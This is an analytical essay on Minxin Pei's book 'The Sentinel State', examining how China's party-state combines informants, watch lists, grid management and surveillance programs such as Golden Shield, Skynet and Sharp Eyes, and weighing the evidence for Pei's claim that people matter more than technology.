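# Minxin Pei on High-Tech Surveillance in China: The Argument of "The Sentinel State"

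## The book, its sources and the human network it describes

*The Sentinel State*, which Harvard University Press published in 2024, is a study of how the Chinese Communist Party watches the people it governs. Its author, Minxin Pei, is a Chinese-American political scientist at Claremont McKenna College in California. Pei argues that surveillance explains why the party kept its monopoly on power as China grew rich, even though many people expected prosperity to bring democracy. He thinks the system runs mainly on labor and organization, with technology extending what party officials, police officers, neighborhood workers and millions of mostly unpaid informants can do. Foreign coverage, by contrast, focuses on facial recognition and big data.

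Pei studied English in Shanghai, received a doctorate in political science from Harvard in 1991, and worked at Princeton and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace before he moved to Claremont in 2009. He is a critic of the party, and several of his earlier books and articles describe a regime in decay. In his curriculum vitae, Pei (2023) lists a seat on the board of the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democratic movements abroad. In 2016 he published an essay whose title called a transition in China more likely than readers thought. He began the research for *The Sentinel State* around the same time, expecting that a weaker economy would push the party to rely more on repression.

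### Preventive repression

The book's central idea is preventive repression, in which a dictatorship uses intelligence, surveillance and intimidation to stop opposition before it acts. Reactive repression comes afterward, through arrests, executions and troops sent against a crowd. In an interview with Kuo, *‘The Sentinel State’*, published by The Diplomat in May 2024, Pei said prevention is attractive because reactive repression costs more and can fail outright, since the army may not carry out its orders in a crisis.

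In 1989, the party sent soldiers against the Tiananmen protesters. It survived, but many people died and its reputation was badly damaged, and its leaders never wanted to go through that again, Pei told Cheung (2024) in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*. Surveillance began long before 1989. Under Mao, the state monitored roughly 20 million people, mostly former landlords, rich peasants and capitalists, and did it crudely, by denying them the freedom to move, Pei told Behuniak (2024) in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”*. Mao's own campaigns repeatedly damaged the surveillance system. The depression that followed the Great Leap Forward forced the state to let many police go, and the party dismantled its spy network during the Cultural Revolution. Only after 1989 did the state invest steadily in surveillance, first in spies and police and later in modern technology.

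It is less clear how much of the party's survival this explains. In a Foreign Affairs review of *The Sentinel State*, Andrew Nathan read Pei as arguing that surveillance, more than economic growth or nationalism, is the key. Pei was more cautious in a February 2024 interview with the China Leadership Monitor, a journal he edits, giving the apparatus "only partial credit" and pointing to the long boom, which left fewer people with a reason to oppose the party. The cautious version is easier to defend because the system had few people to watch during the boom, and its effectiveness in bad years is still unproven.

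### Distributed surveillance

Most dictatorships leave political spying to a secret police force. China splits the work among several security agencies, non-security bodies such as universities, and civilians, at every level of the state. Pei calls this distributed surveillance. It costs less than a secret police force and protects the party from its own security services. Pei told Parete (2024), in *China's Sentinel State*, that a single agency like the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needs a large bureaucracy that could end up threatening the rulers.

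The political-legal committees, party bodies that oversee domestic security at each level of government, coordinate the many organizations involved. According to China Leadership Monitor's *The CCP’s Domestic Security Taskmaster*, their history follows shifts in the party's politics. Reformers around Zhao Ziyang, then the party's general secretary, abolished the central political-legal committee in 1988. The party restored it soon after the Tiananmen crackdown and, from the mid-1990s, kept expanding the powers of the whole network. In 1999 it added a special office to the committees to suppress Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the state had banned.

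The committees are small. Most county-level committees had an authorized staff of about twenty in the late 2010s, and in 1995 the committee of Yuanmo county, in Yunnan, had five people, including the driver. The committees vet police and court officials for loyalty, supervise the building of camera networks and neighborhood grids, and direct extra security at politically sensitive times of the year, but they don't run surveillance operations themselves. They are influential because their heads normally sit in the local party leadership. Pei says that no regime in the Soviet bloc had a comparable bureaucracy.

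*Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) describes how three police bodies divide the work of professional surveillance. The political-security unit of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, handles dissidents, unregistered churches and banned sects. The Ministry of State Security monitors people with foreign connections and does much of the spying on ethnic minorities. One activist told Pei that state security took over her case after she returned from a trip to Taiwan in 2011. Ordinary police stations do the routine checks under the direction of the political police, so the secret police can reach far into society without growing.

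China publishes no total for its political police, so Pei estimates one from a few local figures. The unit in Puyang, a mid-sized city in Henan, had forty officers in 1993, or 2.4 percent of the local force. A district of Urumqi, in Xinjiang, had twenty-four in 2012, or 5.7 percent. Pei assumes a national share of 3 to 5 percent, which gives 60,000 to 100,000 officers out of about 2 million uniformed police. In the interview with Kuo, he mentioned only the top of the range, about 100,000.

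Relative to population, even the top figure is far smaller than East Germany's. The Stasi employed 91,000 full-time officers, one for every 165 people, and the same ratio would give China a secret police of about 8.4 million. The comparison is inexact because the Stasi also spied abroad and the Chinese figure leaves out the Ministry of State Security, whose size is secret. Pei adjusts for the Stasi's foreign work by assuming that only half of the Stasi worked on domestic politics, which still gives a Chinese equivalent of some 4 million. Even if his estimate for China were ten times too low, the lower East German ratio would still produce a larger force. Surveillance can still be extensive with a small secret police because the Chinese system gives most of the work to other people.

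Some of those people work for universities, state-owned enterprises and the semi-official neighborhood committees that run residential areas. Many of these institutions pay for their own security staff and intelligence gathering, which keeps part of the cost off the police budget. By 1997, Wuhan had 370 "national security small groups" inside government agencies, enterprises and other institutions, and all of them helped the state security bureau in some way.

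The largest group is the informants, or *xinxiyuan*, civilians whom local party bodies appear to recruit and mostly do not pay. Pei estimates that they make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. He calls the estimate rough. It extrapolates from figures that some local governments have disclosed, and it counts everyone enrolled, including many who report nothing. The party can recruit on this scale because it controls so many jobs and opportunities, and people know it can punish them for refusing. Only about 3 percent of what informants supply concerns "enemy intelligence", the official category for the activities of people such as dissidents and Falun Gong members. The rest covers the public mood and possible trouble, which a government could otherwise learn about through a free press and elections. The network is partly a substitute for these.

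That estimate does not include spies run by the police. Pei described to Cheung a rare breakdown of their work, which he found in a police history from Shaanxi province. About 10 percent infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 percent watched places such as railway stations, libraries and shopping malls, and the remaining half simply told their handlers what they heard.

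### The two watch lists

One police list of people to watch is called Key Populations. It consists mostly of former convicts, who stay on it for five years after their release, along with drug users and Falun Gong members. It is mainly a public-safety program. Pei estimates that it covers 35 in every 10,000 people, or roughly 5 million, and that only about 3 percent of them, or some 150,000, count as political threats.

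The other list, Key Individuals, is more political and more obscure. Pei told Behuniak that he had never seen a government document explaining it. According to local yearbooks, it includes persistent petitioners (people who take grievances to higher authorities), army veterans, Falun Gong members and believers in underground churches. Local officials probably choose the names, and the political-legal committees collect the data. Pei thinks this list is 15 to 50 percent longer than the police list.

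Pei's published totals for the two lists together differ slightly. He told the China Leadership Monitor in February 2024 that they held 7.3 to 12.7 million people, and told Behuniak on March 5 that they held roughly 8 to 12 million. Cheung presented him with an estimate of 0.76 to 0.91 percent of the population, or 10.6 to 12.7 million people. The book gives a round figure of 1 percent. The figure of 15 million in two of these interviews refers to informants, not to people on the watch lists.

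The upper ends of the ranges nearly match, but the lower ends differ. A list of 4.9 million plus a second one 15 to 50 percent longer comes to between 10.5 and 12.3 million, close to the range Cheung quoted and well above 7.3 million. Pei does not explain the lower figure in the interviews. Overlap may be part of the reason, since he describes both lists as including Falun Gong members, and a simple sum would count some people twice. The safest reading seems to be about 10 to 12 million entries, with perhaps fewer separate people.

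### Grid management

The newest layer of the human network is grid management, which divides communities into units of about 1,000 people and assigns each an attendant who patrols and reports. In his 2021 essay *Grid Management*, Pei traces it to an experiment in Beijing's Dongcheng district in 2004. The party leadership endorsed it for nationwide use in 2013, and by the end of 2016 the state news agency Xinhua was reporting that grids covered 93 percent of urban and rural communities.

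Much of an attendant's work is mundane. Shanghai's rules deal with manhole covers, trash cans and graffiti. But a township in Ningxia, in the northwest, told its attendants in 2019 to visit at least ten households a week, call weekly on drug users, petitioners and members of "evil cults", and see "key petitioners" every day. Attendants there face penalties if their poor work leads to a collective protest.

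Pei doubts that much of the grid system exists as designed. One full-time attendant per grid would require 1.4 million people, whose pay would total 50.4 billion yuan a year, about 4 percent of what local governments spend on public security. Beijing provided no dedicated money, so many local officials gave new titles to people who already worked for neighborhood and village committees. In Dazhou, a municipality in Sichuan, only 3 percent of attendants were paid and full-time. These practices help explain how five provinces together claimed about 1.2 million attendants by 2020. Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*, similarly described the grids as an extension of existing governance structures. Pei found real progress in a few rich cities, where attendants worked alongside cameras and sensors. He judged that the grids elsewhere were still a low-tech tool,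 though good enough to enforce the lockdowns of 2020. In 2024 he still called the system a work in progress.

### What the evidence can support

The central government's records are secret, so Pei relied mainly on local yearbooks, the annual reports of Chinese local governments and agencies. Most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions publish one, and officials who want to record their achievements sometimes inadvertently include sensitive numbers. A library in Hong Kong holds a large collection of these yearbooks. Pei also used police gazettes (histories that police forces write about themselves), policing textbooks, leaked documents and interviews with exiled dissidents, who described what it was like to be a target. Teng Biao, a human rights lawyer, told him how state security agents kidnapped him in March 2008, months before the Beijing Olympics.

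These sources are good evidence that an institution exists and of what officials expect it to do. They are weaker evidence of results, because the officials who report successes also take credit for them. National totals are weaker still, because they are extrapolated from a few local figures, and the places that disclose figures may not be typical.

Scholarly reviewers have mostly accepted Pei’s account. Perry (2024), in *China’s Governance in the “New Era” of Xi Jinping*, compares the book with political scientist Martin Dimitrov’s 2022 study of surveillance in China and communist Bulgaria, which also puts human informants at the center. She thinks their close match lends credibility to both. It does to some extent, but Dimitrov drew on the same kinds of internal documents, gazetteers and yearbooks, so any bias in that material would affect both books. Alrawi (2024), in *Pei’s Sentinel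 State*, finds the argument robust and praises the mix of interviews and documents, but faults Pei for making little use of existing theories of surveillance. Neither reviewer tests Pei’s numerical estimates.

The most serious gap in the sources concerns the technology. Pei told the China Leadership Monitor that "we really do not know much" about how the high-tech system works. The technical details are classified, and outsiders mostly see procurement records, which show what hardware a police force bought but little about how officers use it or how it fits with the work of informants. Chinese authorities also released sensitive material more freely in the 1990s and early 2000s, before facial recognition was mature enough for police use, and several of Pei's most detailed local accounts describe those years. Records from that time would show a labor-intensive system even if technology has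 since become more important. Pei therefore has much firmer evidence that the human network is large than that the technology matters less.

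## What Golden Shield, Skynet and Sharp Eyes do

Local police in China had no cameras to photograph crime scenes in the 1980s, Pei said on the American radio program *Inside China's citizen spy network* (WBUR, 2024). He thinks the country had no advanced surveillance technology until around 2009, although the police had begun linking their records a few years earlier. Three national programs account for much of the surveillance technology that came later. Golden Shield connects police databases, Skynet watches city streets, and Sharp Eyes extends video surveillance to the countryside.

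### Golden Shield

Sources date Golden Shield differently because it started in stages. According to Xu (2020), *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the Ministry of Public Security proposed it in 1998, and the central government approved it and began paying for it in 2001. It began operating in 2003, and the ministry finished the first phase in 2005. The central government covered most of the cost, which is unusual because local governments pay for about 85 percent of domestic security.

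The core of the program is a set of population databases. Each local platform stores residents' photos, identity numbers, addresses and household members, and connects to similar databases across the country. A separate database covers people the police have singled out for monitoring. Between 2003 and 2006 the ministry logged personal information on 96 percent of citizens, according to state media reports cited in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson 2020). The police track where those citizens go through terminals that scan identity cards in hotels, internet cafes, stations, airports and ticket offices.

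People often confuse Golden Shield with the Great Firewall, the censorship system that blocks foreign websites. Golden Shield mainly helps the police identify people, but it overlaps somewhat with the Great Firewall because it also has internet tools. Xu describes software that searches websites and social media for keywords and reports signs of unrest to local police, and other tools that can attack websites or plant posts. The police can also match an internet address to the population database to find out who wrote something.

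Pei is mainly interested in identification. He told Parete that his book leaves censorship aside, and that a lesser-known part of internet surveillance is the technology that records who is online. He thought this technology worked well enough that a proposed national internet ID would add little.

Linking the databases did not by itself make the police better at using them. According to *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017), police departments in the 1980s and 1990s treated intelligence as their own property and withheld or discarded what they could not use themselves. In 2004 China's police chiefs agreed on a plan for a shared intelligence system. They later adopted "intelligence-led policing", a British model in which analysts' assessments guide where the police send officers and money. New intelligence departments, from the county level up to the ministry, combined reports from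 different branches. One Chinese analyst counted 28,000 people working in them in 2015.

Schwarck concludes that the reforms made the ministry a competent intelligence organization. He relies largely on Chinese police scholars and officials, who are more reliable sources on the reorganization than on its results. But his account fits Pei's view that technology depends on organization, since the police had to hire analysts and change how departments worked together. People also had to collect much of the information. Pei found a 2006 reference to special databases that Beijing's political police kept on "evil cults" and terrorism, and he links them to investigations the ministry had ordered in 2002.

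### Skynet

The police ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched Skynet in 2005, two years after a related program, Safe Cities. Skynet sends footage from main roads, security checkpoints and other public places to command centers. Peterson notes that by 2018 it reportedly had 20 million cameras in 16 cities, provinces and municipalities.

Pei told Kuo that Skynet covers only urban areas and that only the police have access to it. He infers that it is more secure than Sharp Eyes and probably uses the most advanced technology. Facial recognition was not good enough for surveillance in the mid-2000s, so in its early years Skynet probably gave officers more footage to look through without identifying the people in it.

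Purchasing records fit that timeline. Of the government contracts that the online magazine ChinaFile examined, only one mentioned the "human face" in 2009, compared with about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019. State media have claimed that Skynet can scan the whole Chinese population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. Peterson rejects this, citing a vice president of Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, who said its technology would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. The vice president's estimate dates from 2020 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of what the police can do now.

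### Sharp Eyes

Pei dates Sharp Eyes to 2016. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* dates it to 2015, when nine party and state bodies issued the policy behind it. Pei may be dating the rollout instead. Sharp Eyes was meant to cover all "key public spaces" with video by the end of 2020, and to connect rural and urban systems.

Local political-legal committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, Pei told Kuo. The police have full access, but local government bodies, businesses and residential communities build and pay for many of its parts. Pei thinks this may make it less sophisticated and less secure than Skynet. In some places, residents could also watch the surveillance feeds. In Linyi, the Shandong city where the program began, officials upgraded cable boxes so that people could view the feeds on their televisions and report crimes with the remote control.

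Sharp Eyes added coverage of the countryside and brought newer equipment. By the time it started, facial recognition was widely available and phone tracking had improved. Part of the program replaced Skynet's outdated technology, so Pei describes the two systems as broadly similar today.

The purchasing records make the division between the two programs look less neat. Police bureaus made up about 65 percent of the buyers in roughly 22,000 contracts, and political-legal committees about 7 percent. Those figures cover all surveillance purchases from 2004 to 2020, so they do not show who bought the equipment for Sharp Eyes. But one notice about Sharp Eyes describes the police as "responsible" for it, and ChinaFile found that the equipment bought for the two programs did not differ much. The committees may coordinate a network that the police largely buy and use. Pei suggests that Sharp Eyes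 has weaker technology, but he seems to infer this from who pays for it, and these records give the idea little support.

### Following one person

When someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police will know where she is as soon as she turns on her phone, Pei told Cheung. When she checks into a hotel, its system automatically sends her identity to the police, he told Barboza (2022) in *Minxin Pei on the Biggest Misperception about China's Surveillance State*. At an internet cafe, she has to scan her national identity card before using a computer, so the police know which one she is using. Cameras at a busy intersection may also capture her face.

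If she is not on a watch list, probably nobody will look at any of this. Pei told WBUR that the police can find out who and where a person is "if they really want to". They watch people on the lists much more closely and learn when one of them goes online or lands in another city. A local official in Sichuan told Xu about a similar alert in 2015. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

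Even this routine tracking involves people. The police designate some hotel workers as informants to report suspicious guests. Print shops need a police license and must report suspicious activity. Pei told Barboza that officers tap the phones of the most important targets and visit them regularly.

Pei was describing what he had read, and said in 2024 that he had not been to China for about nine years, but other sources support much of his account. Human Rights Watch (2017) described a project called Police Cloud that collects medical histories, supermarket memberships and delivery records and links much of this to national identity numbers. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari 2025), from a newsletter by journalists who have worked in China, examined a 2018 police handbook with screenshots of a system used in Hunan province. The screenshots show hotel check-ins logged in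 real time, train and air journeys, call records, bank records and warnings when "high risk" people arrive in an officer's area. An officer apparently needed only a login and internal permission, not a court order.

The system may work less smoothly in daily use than screenshots in a handbook suggest. NetAskari notes that many regional officers used to lack the training to enter data properly, and that information can still arrive late. But its writers say the police sometimes found them surprisingly quickly on reporting trips, and occasionally met them at the station or airport.

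Phone tracking had its largest test during the pandemic. Peterson reports that one health app, Alipay Health Code, had 700 million users in more than 200 cities, and that an analysis of its code found that it shared data with the police ministry. Pei told Parete that phone monitoring was crucial to enforcing the lockdowns, but that facial recognition was not very useful because people were indoors.

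Phones also helped the police after the November 2022 protests against those lockdowns. Many protesters wore masks and hoods but carried their phones. According to Pei, the police used location data to work out who had been there and visited every one of them. This is probably his best example of technology doing something informants could not easily have done. But the protesters were not on the watch lists, so the system identified them only after they had protested.

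### What governments bought

ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, provides the broadest independent evidence on the hardware. It draws on about 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to mid-May 2020. The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019. At least 998 counties, about a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. Contracts that mentioned Sharp Eyes totaled more than 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) between 2016 and 2020.

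Local plans could be very detailed. Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, sought to buy at least 1,400 cameras between 2006 and 2019, including 300 for facial recognition. Officials wanted them at the entrances to restaurants, kindergartens, cinemas and a martial arts gym. Two counties in Gansu wanted software that would give everyone caught on camera a daily risk score, based partly on whether they had entered an area for the first time. But Chongxin, another county in Gansu, sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019 and listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. Three were for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

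The systems were also poorly connected. There was no single national database of surveillance data, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, and officials were still buying technology to connect local networks. Batke and Ohlberg wrote that the systems were only partly coordinated and that it was unclear how well they worked. They also argued that surveillance does not have to work perfectly to be an effective means of control.

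Procurement records contain little information about how officers use the equipment, so the study can't settle whether Pei is right about the relative importance of people and technology. But it is strong evidence that Chinese officials didn't regard the technology as a minor addition.

### Did policing rise or fall?

Xu studied how local repression changed after the systems arrived. He argues that dictators usually don't know who their most determined opponents are, because people hide their views. Dictators therefore spend money on welfare and public services to keep everyone else from joining a protest. Once digital surveillance helps them find their opponents, they can arrest them and rely less on public spending.

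To test this, Xu compared changes in counties that had the new systems with changes in counties that did not. This removes lasting differences between places, but assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. He first looked at spending from 1994 to 2007. The police ministry had given awards to about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) for finishing the first phase of Golden Shield, and he treated the other 280 as not having finished it. Counties in the first group went on to spend 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts. A second method, which accounted for earlier spending, gave an increase of 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

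Xu then looked at 660 counties and districts that piloted street cameras in three waves, completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. He used a US congressional commission's list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. The pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more activists per year than the others. That is small in absolute terms, but the average was only 0.13 per county, so Xu describes it as almost a doubling. The result held when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

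Policing rose by both measures. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, and the total shortfall in public spending was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending.

The evidence has some limits. The spending data cover only two years after the first phase ended, and they include spending on ordinary crime fighting. The list of detentions contains only cases that human rights groups and others managed to record. Places that won awards for finishing early may have had more ambitious police forces, which could have increased their spending anyway, though Xu found that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand once he weighted the data.

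Xu's results partly support Pei's argument. If technology simply replaced police work, local security spending should have fallen. Instead it rose, even though Xu's figures exclude most of the cost of Golden Shield itself. But spending doesn't show how many officers there were, and the data don't cover unpaid informants. Xu also thinks digital surveillance relies less on human agents than the Stasi's methods did. His results suggest that the technology matters a good deal, since detentions rose where cameras were installed.

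That effect may not last. By 2017 the pilot counties and the others had similar numbers of detentions. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he cannot tell which from his data. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, similarly argue that surveillance makes ordinary citizens more compliant in everyday life, but less so as they get used to it and revise their view of the risks.

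### The networks since 2020

ChinaFile's records stop in May 2020 and Xu's in 2017, so neither describes the present system. More recent sources suggest that it has become denser and more ordinary. *Reassurance and pride* (2026) studies 8,096 posts about Skynet and Sharp Eyes by government and state media accounts on the social network Weibo, and treats digital surveillance as a routine part of governing. A national regulation from 2025 covers public video systems, according to *Skynet, Sharp Eyes, and the Public Video System*, a page on Deconstructing the CCP, an anonymous website hostile to the party.

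The number of cameras is harder to establish. Chik, in the South China Morning Post, gave a figure of at least 200 million in 2020, ten times the number reported for Skynet two years earlier. The two figures probably count different things. Peterson warned that there were no independently verified figures for how many cameras were public or private, no reliable breakdown of how many had facial recognition, and no certainty about which ones fed into police systems. The 200 million figure is too old to use as a current total, and even an up-to-date one would not show how many cameras the police can use.

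The data networks may matter more. NetAskari wrote in December 2025 that China's growing reliance on apps had made police surveillance denser and more efficient. The effort to combine different police forces' records was unfinished, and many loopholes remained.

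## Why Pei thinks the technology depends on people

Pei told the China Leadership Monitor in February 2024 that the technology had greatly enhanced the party's capacity for surveillance, and told Cheung a month later that it makes the Chinese system much more powerful than the Stasi. But he thinks the system depends mainly on labor and organization. According to the Hoover Institution's *How Does China Spy on Its People?*, the abstract of a lecture by Pei, technology gave the party a "complementary, but not substitutive, tool".

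Pei sometimes makes a stronger claim. In his 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Why China Can't Export Its Model of Surveillance*, he wrote that informers and spies, more than cameras or AI, have allowed Beijing to suppress dissent. This is harder to prove than the claim that machines can't replace people, which only requires him to find essential jobs that machines can't do. He would have to compare how much people and technology each contribute, and official secrecy makes that very difficult.

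There is some historical support for Pei's view. He said on the podcast Democracy Paradox in 2024 that the party ran a primitive but quite effective surveillance system in the 1950s with manpower alone. It has never run the technology without people. But Pei also told WBUR that the party originally relied on labor because China was poor and had no technology. If poverty was the main reason, a richer China might be able to replace that labor with technology. His argument therefore depends on the specific jobs that he thinks still need people.

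### Blind spots and door knocking

Many devices are easy to evade. A mask or a hat makes facial recognition harder, and a Faraday bag, a pouch that blocks radio signals, hides a phone. Pei tested this by wrapping his iPhone in aluminum foil and calling it from his house phone, and it didn't ring. In his essay on the secret police, Pei adds that people can defeat listening devices by whispering or turning on the television.

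Cameras also mostly record what people do in public, and they can't show what people are thinking. Pei told Democracy Paradox that he had come across many references to the mental state of suspects. He thinks the police need informants to learn this, because someone has to get close to the suspects and talk to them.

These tricks work better for an afternoon than in everyday life. Foil doesn't help anyone get past an identity check at a hotel or railway station, and Pei himself says people can no longer leave home without their phones. He also thinks facial recognition is fairly good at tracking people in public if they are on the watch lists. So he is right that there are gaps, but their size is unclear.

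Informants fill some of the gaps in surveillance technology. In 2008, they told police in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, that middle school teachers were trying to use the internet to organize a strike. In 1994, the political police in Zhuzhou, Hunan, used "technical means" and "inside informers" to track a former student leader from the Tiananmen protests. They then pressured his business so that he couldn't use it to fund politics.

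If a target's phone is off, somebody has to go and look for him. Before the national legislature meets each March, teams of police and local officials visit people on the watch lists to check that they are at home and tell them not to go anywhere. Pei told Democracy Paradox that "you cannot send a robot to do the job."

Better sensors might reduce the need for officials to visit people to check where they are, but a visit is also a warning. Preventive repression works partly because targets know that the state is watching them. Pei told Barboza that police in the 1990s sometimes took dissidents out to dinner to warn them. A phone message could contain the same warning, but it would probably be less frightening than officials at the door. The need to intimidate people in person seems to be Pei's best reason for thinking that the technology depends on people, because it applies even if the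 equipment works well.

### Sensitive dates and party meetings

The work increases around politically sensitive dates. In 1999 the state security bureau in Liupanshui, a city in Guizhou, did extra security work during six such periods, including the tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown and the fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic. Local authorities sometimes assign a team of five to watch one important target.

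The low end of Pei's range for the two watch lists is 7.3 million people. If 1 percent of them each needed a team of five, 73,000 targets would require 365,000 watchers, compared with about 100,000 political-security police. If those officers did nothing else, they could watch only 20,000 people, or fewer than 3 in every 1,000 on the lists.

The 1 percent is hypothetical, since Pei doesn't say how many targets get a full team, and the calculation ignores shifts. But it suggests that close watching would quickly occupy all the political police, leaving most of the work to ordinary officers, village officials and neighborhood workers.

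Someone also has to coordinate all these people. At the start of each year, the central political-legal committee holds a conference to set the domestic security agenda, and local committees pass it down through their own meetings. Pei thinks people do this far better than technology. He offers little evidence for this, but it is plausible, because much of the task is getting separate organizations to cooperate. That takes officials who can order a university, for example, to assign staff to watch its students.

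Pei told Barboza that the system is very efficient when China's central leaders give clear instructions, but that nobody knows how it would perform if those leaders were in conflict or their signals were unclear.

### The cost of the equipment

Pei told Cheung that people wrongly expect high-tech surveillance to save money. Facial recognition cameras need constant cleaning because China is very dusty. Data networks are prone to glitches, and the equipment needs regular upgrades. Local governments bear most of the cost, and many are short of money, so Pei expects a weak economy to damage the technology first. He told Parete that corruption could make this worse if security officials spend the money on better facilities and higher salaries for themselves.

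This doesn't show that people are cheaper. Pei expects informants to want more pay when the economy is bad, and full-time grid attendants are expensive too. The party also has to keep offering unpaid informants benefits such as jobs, business permits and places in graduate school.

The party can also pressure people into becoming informants. A taxi driver has to renew his license every year, Pei told WBUR, so he can hardly refuse when the police ask. But informants recruited this way may not be very good.

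### Zero-Covid and the November 2022 protests

Pei thinks the lockdowns under zero-Covid, China's policy of trying to stop every outbreak, needed both the technology and the human network. The government worked with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent on phone apps that gave people colored health codes. Anyone who had been even remotely close to a person who tested positive got a yellow code and couldn't go anywhere. Grid attendants supervised people where they lived.

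He also calls the pandemic a limited test. He guesses that about half the population complied out of self-interest, staying home because they didn't want to get sick. It is easier to enforce a rule that many people want to follow than to stop people from opposing the government.

The protests of November 2022 surprised the authorities. Pei told Cheung that the system monitors known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones, and these protesters were not on the watch lists.

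The authorities were also slow to react. The protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. Pei thinks the first 24 hours are crucial because people elsewhere will copy the first protest if the police don't stop it.

Pei told WBUR that police used phone location data to crush the protests against zero-Covid within 48 hours and arrest most of the participants. He gave no source for either claim. The government dropped the policy soon afterward, so the protesters got much of what they wanted even though the police had identified them.

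The protests support Pei's view that the technology works best when people have already identified whom to watch. But the informants don't seem to have given the leadership a useful warning either, even though most of their reports are about the public mood.

Pei's explanation is that Xi Jinping, China's leader, didn't want to relax the policy before a party congress in October gave him a third term, and that the people around him didn't want to tell him how bad things were. If so, information may have reached officials who didn't pass it on. That would be a failure of the party organization, which Pei considers the system's main strength.

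The phone tracking is harder to fit into Pei's argument. Officers still had to visit people and arrest them, but they needed the data to know where to go. But this was reactive repression, so the technology was most useful after prevention had failed. The arrests may still have deterred people from protesting again.

Olivia Cheung, a China scholar at King's College London, notes in her Pacific Affairs review of the book that the party had expanded grid management just before the protests, and they happened anyway. She concludes that the party may not be able to count on surveillance in a crisis, when people think it is governing badly. Pei similarly warns that effective surveillance may lead the party to neglect greater threats to its power.

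### How much informants report

The informants recruited by local party bodies deliver an average of 0.4 pieces of information each, apparently per year, since the figure comes from local governments' annual reports. At least 60 percent must therefore deliver nothing, and more if some informants report more than once. Pei thinks many people agree to become informants because refusing has consequences, but then avoid spying on their neighbors and colleagues because they dislike doing it.

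Few of the reports concern enemies of the state. About 70 percent cover social problems such as unemployment and housing prices, and 20 to 30 percent describe reactions to government policies, leaders and major events. If the averages hold nationally, Pei's estimate of the number of informants implies about 4 to 6 million reports, of which 3 percent, or 120,000 to 185,000, would concern enemies of the state.

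Pei says that share is so low because China had few active opponents while the economy was doing well, and because those it had were careful to hide from informants.

These figures weaken any argument that relies on the size of the network, because most of the fifteen million informants may do nothing. The comparison with East Germany also weakens such arguments. Pei told Democracy Paradox that the Stasi had about 190,000 informants, or slightly more than 1 percent of the population, which is close to his estimate for China. If China's surveillance is much more powerful with a similar share of informants and far fewer secret police, something else must explain the difference. Pei credits China's better organization, but also its technology.

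His account does allow a reply, because the 0.4 average leaves out police spies, some of whom infiltrate dissident groups, and the officials who visit and follow targets. The spies are a smaller group. In Shaanxi, the one province that disclosed a figure, police informants made up about 4 in every 10,000 people. The political police in an average city or prefecture collect only several hundred pieces of relevant intelligence a year, but a single report from inside a group could be worth more than thousands about house prices.

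Pei also argues that informants can be useful without reporting anything. If people know that a neighbor or colleague might be spying on them, they trust each other less and find it harder to organize. This is a reasonable argument, but it applies to cameras too, since people may behave more carefully in front of a camera even if nobody is watching the footage.

The low output of informants therefore doesn't refute the claim that the system needs people, though it makes it harder to argue that informants matter more than machines. No similar figure exists for how often cameras or phone tracking produce useful political intelligence, so nobody outside the system can properly compare them with informants.

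### Why other governments can't copy it

Pei uses the same reasoning to argue that other dictatorships can buy Chinese equipment but can't reproduce the Chinese system. They "cannot import the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), he told the China Leadership Monitor. The party is Leninist, meaning it is disciplined and hierarchical, with branches throughout the government, the economy and society. A government that doesn't control so many jobs and institutions would struggle to recruit millions of mostly unpaid informants or make companies spy on their own workers.

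Pei thinks the equipment is useful even without the party. Chinese hardware is relatively cheap, police have tested it in the field, and Chinese companies can service it at low cost. Pei told Kuo that authoritarian governments importing it will see a "real and substantial improvement" in their surveillance. He doubts that American sanctions on the manufacturers would have much long-term effect, because China now develops and makes most of the technology itself. He thinks public opposition in the importing countries would be a better defense.

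The title of his Foreign Affairs essay can therefore mislead. China can export tools that make other governments more repressive, even though it can't export the whole system. A weak dictatorship might only need to find a few hundred activists, which is much easier than monitoring a country of 1.4 billion people.

Pei's argument applies less well to countries such as Vietnam, where a communist party already has a structure similar to China's. In these interviews he doesn't examine any country that has imported the surveillance equipment, so he mostly infers his argument from how the system works in China.

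### What happens if the lists double

Pei thinks the system works because it watches only about 1 percent of the population. If a long slump led another 1 percent to protest or otherwise oppose the government, they could overwhelm the system. The police could add names to a database fairly easily, but they would also have more people to visit and follow. In the earlier illustration, doubling the lists would raise the number of watchers from 365,000 to 730,000.

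In a slump, the party would want more informants, but unhappy people might be less willing to spy for it. Pei told Democracy Paradox that he didn't know whether the number of informants would rise or fall.

The 2 percent threshold is a guess. Pei doesn't estimate how many people the police and local officials could watch if they had to. The 20 million people the state monitored under Mao were at least 2 percent of the population at the time, so the party has monitored a similar share before, though with cruder methods.

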